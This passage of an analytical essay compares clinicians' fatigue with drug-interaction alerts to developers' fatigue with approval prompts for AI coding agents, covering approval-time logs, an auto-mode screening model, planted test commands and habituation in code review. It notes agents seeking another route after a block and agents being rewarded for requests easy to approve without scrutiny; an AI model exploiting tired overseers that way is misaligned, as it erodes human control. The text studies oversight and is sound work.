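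Approving prompt C was the mistake. The developer spent nine seconds on it and read the command, but assumed it concerned branches on their own machine. Prompt D has the longest time in the log, but the developer was in a meeting for nearly all of it and clicked "approve" a second after sitting down. Raising the limit to 10 seconds would flag C, but it would also flag most of the correct approvals on an ordinary day and still miss D.

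Time cut-offs can work under narrower conditions, and Wu and colleagues used one to remove careless responses from their own survey. Everyone answered the same questionnaire, and the completion times of the 379 respondents, recruited through social media and referrals, fell visibly into a fast group and a slow one. A statistical model put the boundary at 13.2 minutes, and they excluded the 251 people who finished in under 13. Approving a test run and approving a deletion, however, are different tasks, and nobody has shown that approval times fall into a careless group and a careful one.

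### Where prompts and alerts differ

The clinical record is useful here because, with both drug-interaction alerts and approval prompts, one click lets the work continue, the alternative means more work, and a wrong click seldom leads to anything the person notices. Most inappropriate overrides in the Boston intensive-care study led to no recorded injury, and a developer who approves a command that exposes a password may not hear about it for months, if ever. Prompts differ from alerts in other ways, and those differences don't all have the same implications.

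A drug-interaction alert appears because a rule has found a possible error. By default, Claude Code has asked before running commands or changing files, whether or not anything looked wrong. A quick approval is therefore less suspicious than a quick override, since the action is more likely to be harmless. But dangerous approvals are harder to find afterwards when they are rare. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, and flagging quick approvals caught every dangerous one and half of the safe ones, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. After many harmless prompts, people also come to expect the next one to be harmless.

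This difference is shrinking. In auto mode, which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, the second AI model lets most actions through and blocks those that look dangerous. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. When it asks, the prompt signals a suspected error, as a drug alert does, and may have the same problem with false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the screening model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and caught 83% of 52 genuinely excessive ones. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, it would block about 48 of every 10,000 actions, and about 8 of those would be dangerous. If all 48 reached the developer, five out of six would be false alarms.

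The same drug pairs recur, so a cardiologist who has seen a warning about two drugs fifty times already knows the content of the next one, although the patient is different. Commands vary more, and two that look alike can do very different things. The prompt usually shows the command, and the user has to work out its effect, whereas the alert at Leuven listed the possible effects on the patient. Recognizing a command at a glance is therefore a weaker reason to approve it quickly than recognizing an alert is to override it quickly. The exception is a command that repeats exactly and does the same thing each time, like the test run.

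The prescriber has also chosen the drug, usually for a reason, and may have checked the patient's results before the alert opened, whereas an agent's command is chosen by the agent. A developer who has been watching each step may know why the command is there, but one who has been working on something else first learns of it from the prompt. A very short time before approving a command is therefore more worrying than a very short time before overriding a drug alert. Developers often do watch, though. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they followed the agent's output and stepped in when needed. A log that records only the prompt would not show this, just as hospital logs do not show a pharmacist's earlier checks.

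Someone else may catch a mistaken override. At Leuven a pharmacist reviewed the reasons physicians gave for overriding, and a prescriber can often still stop a drug the next day. An agent runs an approved command at once, and deleting data can be irreversible, so for some actions a wrong approval could do more harm than a wrong override. Changes to files inside a project usually stay in its version history, where a developer can review and undo them, so approving those quickly may be sensible.

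Fatigue leads clinicians to disagree with the software by overriding its warnings, but it leads developers to agree with the software by approving an agent's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes watching for a falling rate of disagreement with an agent, and cites the New York study by Ancker and colleagues on how acceptance shifts with fatigue. That study is a weaker precedent than the citation suggests, because it found little sign that clinicians became desensitised to new reminders. The general lesson still applies to approval prompts if the measure is how often people choose the button that lets work continue.

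### Measurements the clinical studies support

In the Duke logs, times depended heavily on the kind of alert and on what the clinician had to do to close it. An analysis of approval times should therefore compare only prompts with the same kind of action, the same display and the same way of answering. The time people take to approve test runs is a poor guide to the time they take to approve deletions, and a company that redesigns its prompts has to start a new series of measurements. The switch to auto mode also makes times harder to compare, because the remaining prompts concern more unusual and riskier commands. The median time could rise even if nobody has become more careful.

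An average can also change because different people are being counted, even if no one's behavior has changed. Following each person from the first prompt onwards, as Wang and colleagues did with the catheter alert, avoids this problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later code reviews by the same 400 reviewers, 11,429 reviews in all. Code review is a slower check, in which a person reads an agent's finished changes before they join the project. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over the whole period, the average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

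The median time from submission to review, however, rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the code changes were mostly waiting in a queue, much as an abandoned alert waits on a screen. A team that watched only this figure might mistake the wait for more careful review. Yu and colleagues interpret the extra approvals and fewer comments as habituation. Better code would also produce both, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to fix, and the agents received updates during the period. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

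Approval prompts have a further complication because users can switch them off. Newer users of Claude Code let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving certain commands in advance. In Singapore, the physicians who dismissed the catheter alert most often also saw it most often, but the people most tired of approval prompts stop seeing them. Those still in the log after hundreds of prompts may therefore be unusually patient, and the time they spend on each prompt could understate how far attention falls.

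A log should also separate reading from typing. If a prompt requires the user to type "delete" before going ahead, the extra two seconds are spent typing. Recording the first keystroke as well as the final answer would give a cleaner measure of reading time. Recording when the prompt was at the front of the screen, as the program in Taiwan did for alerts, would remove most of the 22 minutes from prompt D. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulated AI tool for psychologists, borrows the hospital "soft stop", an extra click or short justification, and cites evidence that it reduces inappropriate prescribing. A soft stop may help for some decisions, but prescribers at the Veterans Affairs centres left half of their required reasons blank, so a designer should check whether the extra step changes decisions and not only how long they take.

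Approval times are much more informative when the right answer is known. Chart reviewers supply that answer for drug alerts, and planted requests can do the same for prompts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says firms that rely on human approval should show that it works. The evidence would include how long people take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch planted proposals that are wrong but harmless, which the firm blocks before they take effect. A test should also include proposals that deserve approval, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues report legitimate approvals alongside forbidden ones.

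The planted command has to be one that nearly everyone would refuse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that people who labelled 125 agent actions by risk agreed with a kappa of 0.52, well below the 0.79 to 0.97 that reviewers of drug-alert overrides achieved. Those reviewers worked from written criteria, which may explain part of the gap. Without such criteria, a company would often mark users wrong over a reasonable difference of opinion. Restricting the test to obvious dangers avoids this, but a user who passes it might still miss a less obvious problem, such as a file the agent built from data it wasn't allowed to use.

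Planted commands also work better for testing groups than individuals. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 17% to 5%, a company would need about 100 planted commands early and another 100 late. It could spread these over 200 people, but no single developer would tolerate so many, and anyone who saw them regularly would begin to expect them. For one person, it is more practical to check whether they slow down when an unfamiliar and risky command appears in the usual approval window. The same comparison could separate habit from confidence in prescribers.

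If a company collects these data, how it uses them will affect what they measure. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring approvals is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge performance. They also point out that agent developers may train agents on users' approvals, in which case approvals from tired users would reward the agent for requests that are easy to approve without much thought. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A developer who learns that the company records how long approvals take can wait before clicking, which would lengthen the recorded times without making the developer more likely to refuse a planted command.
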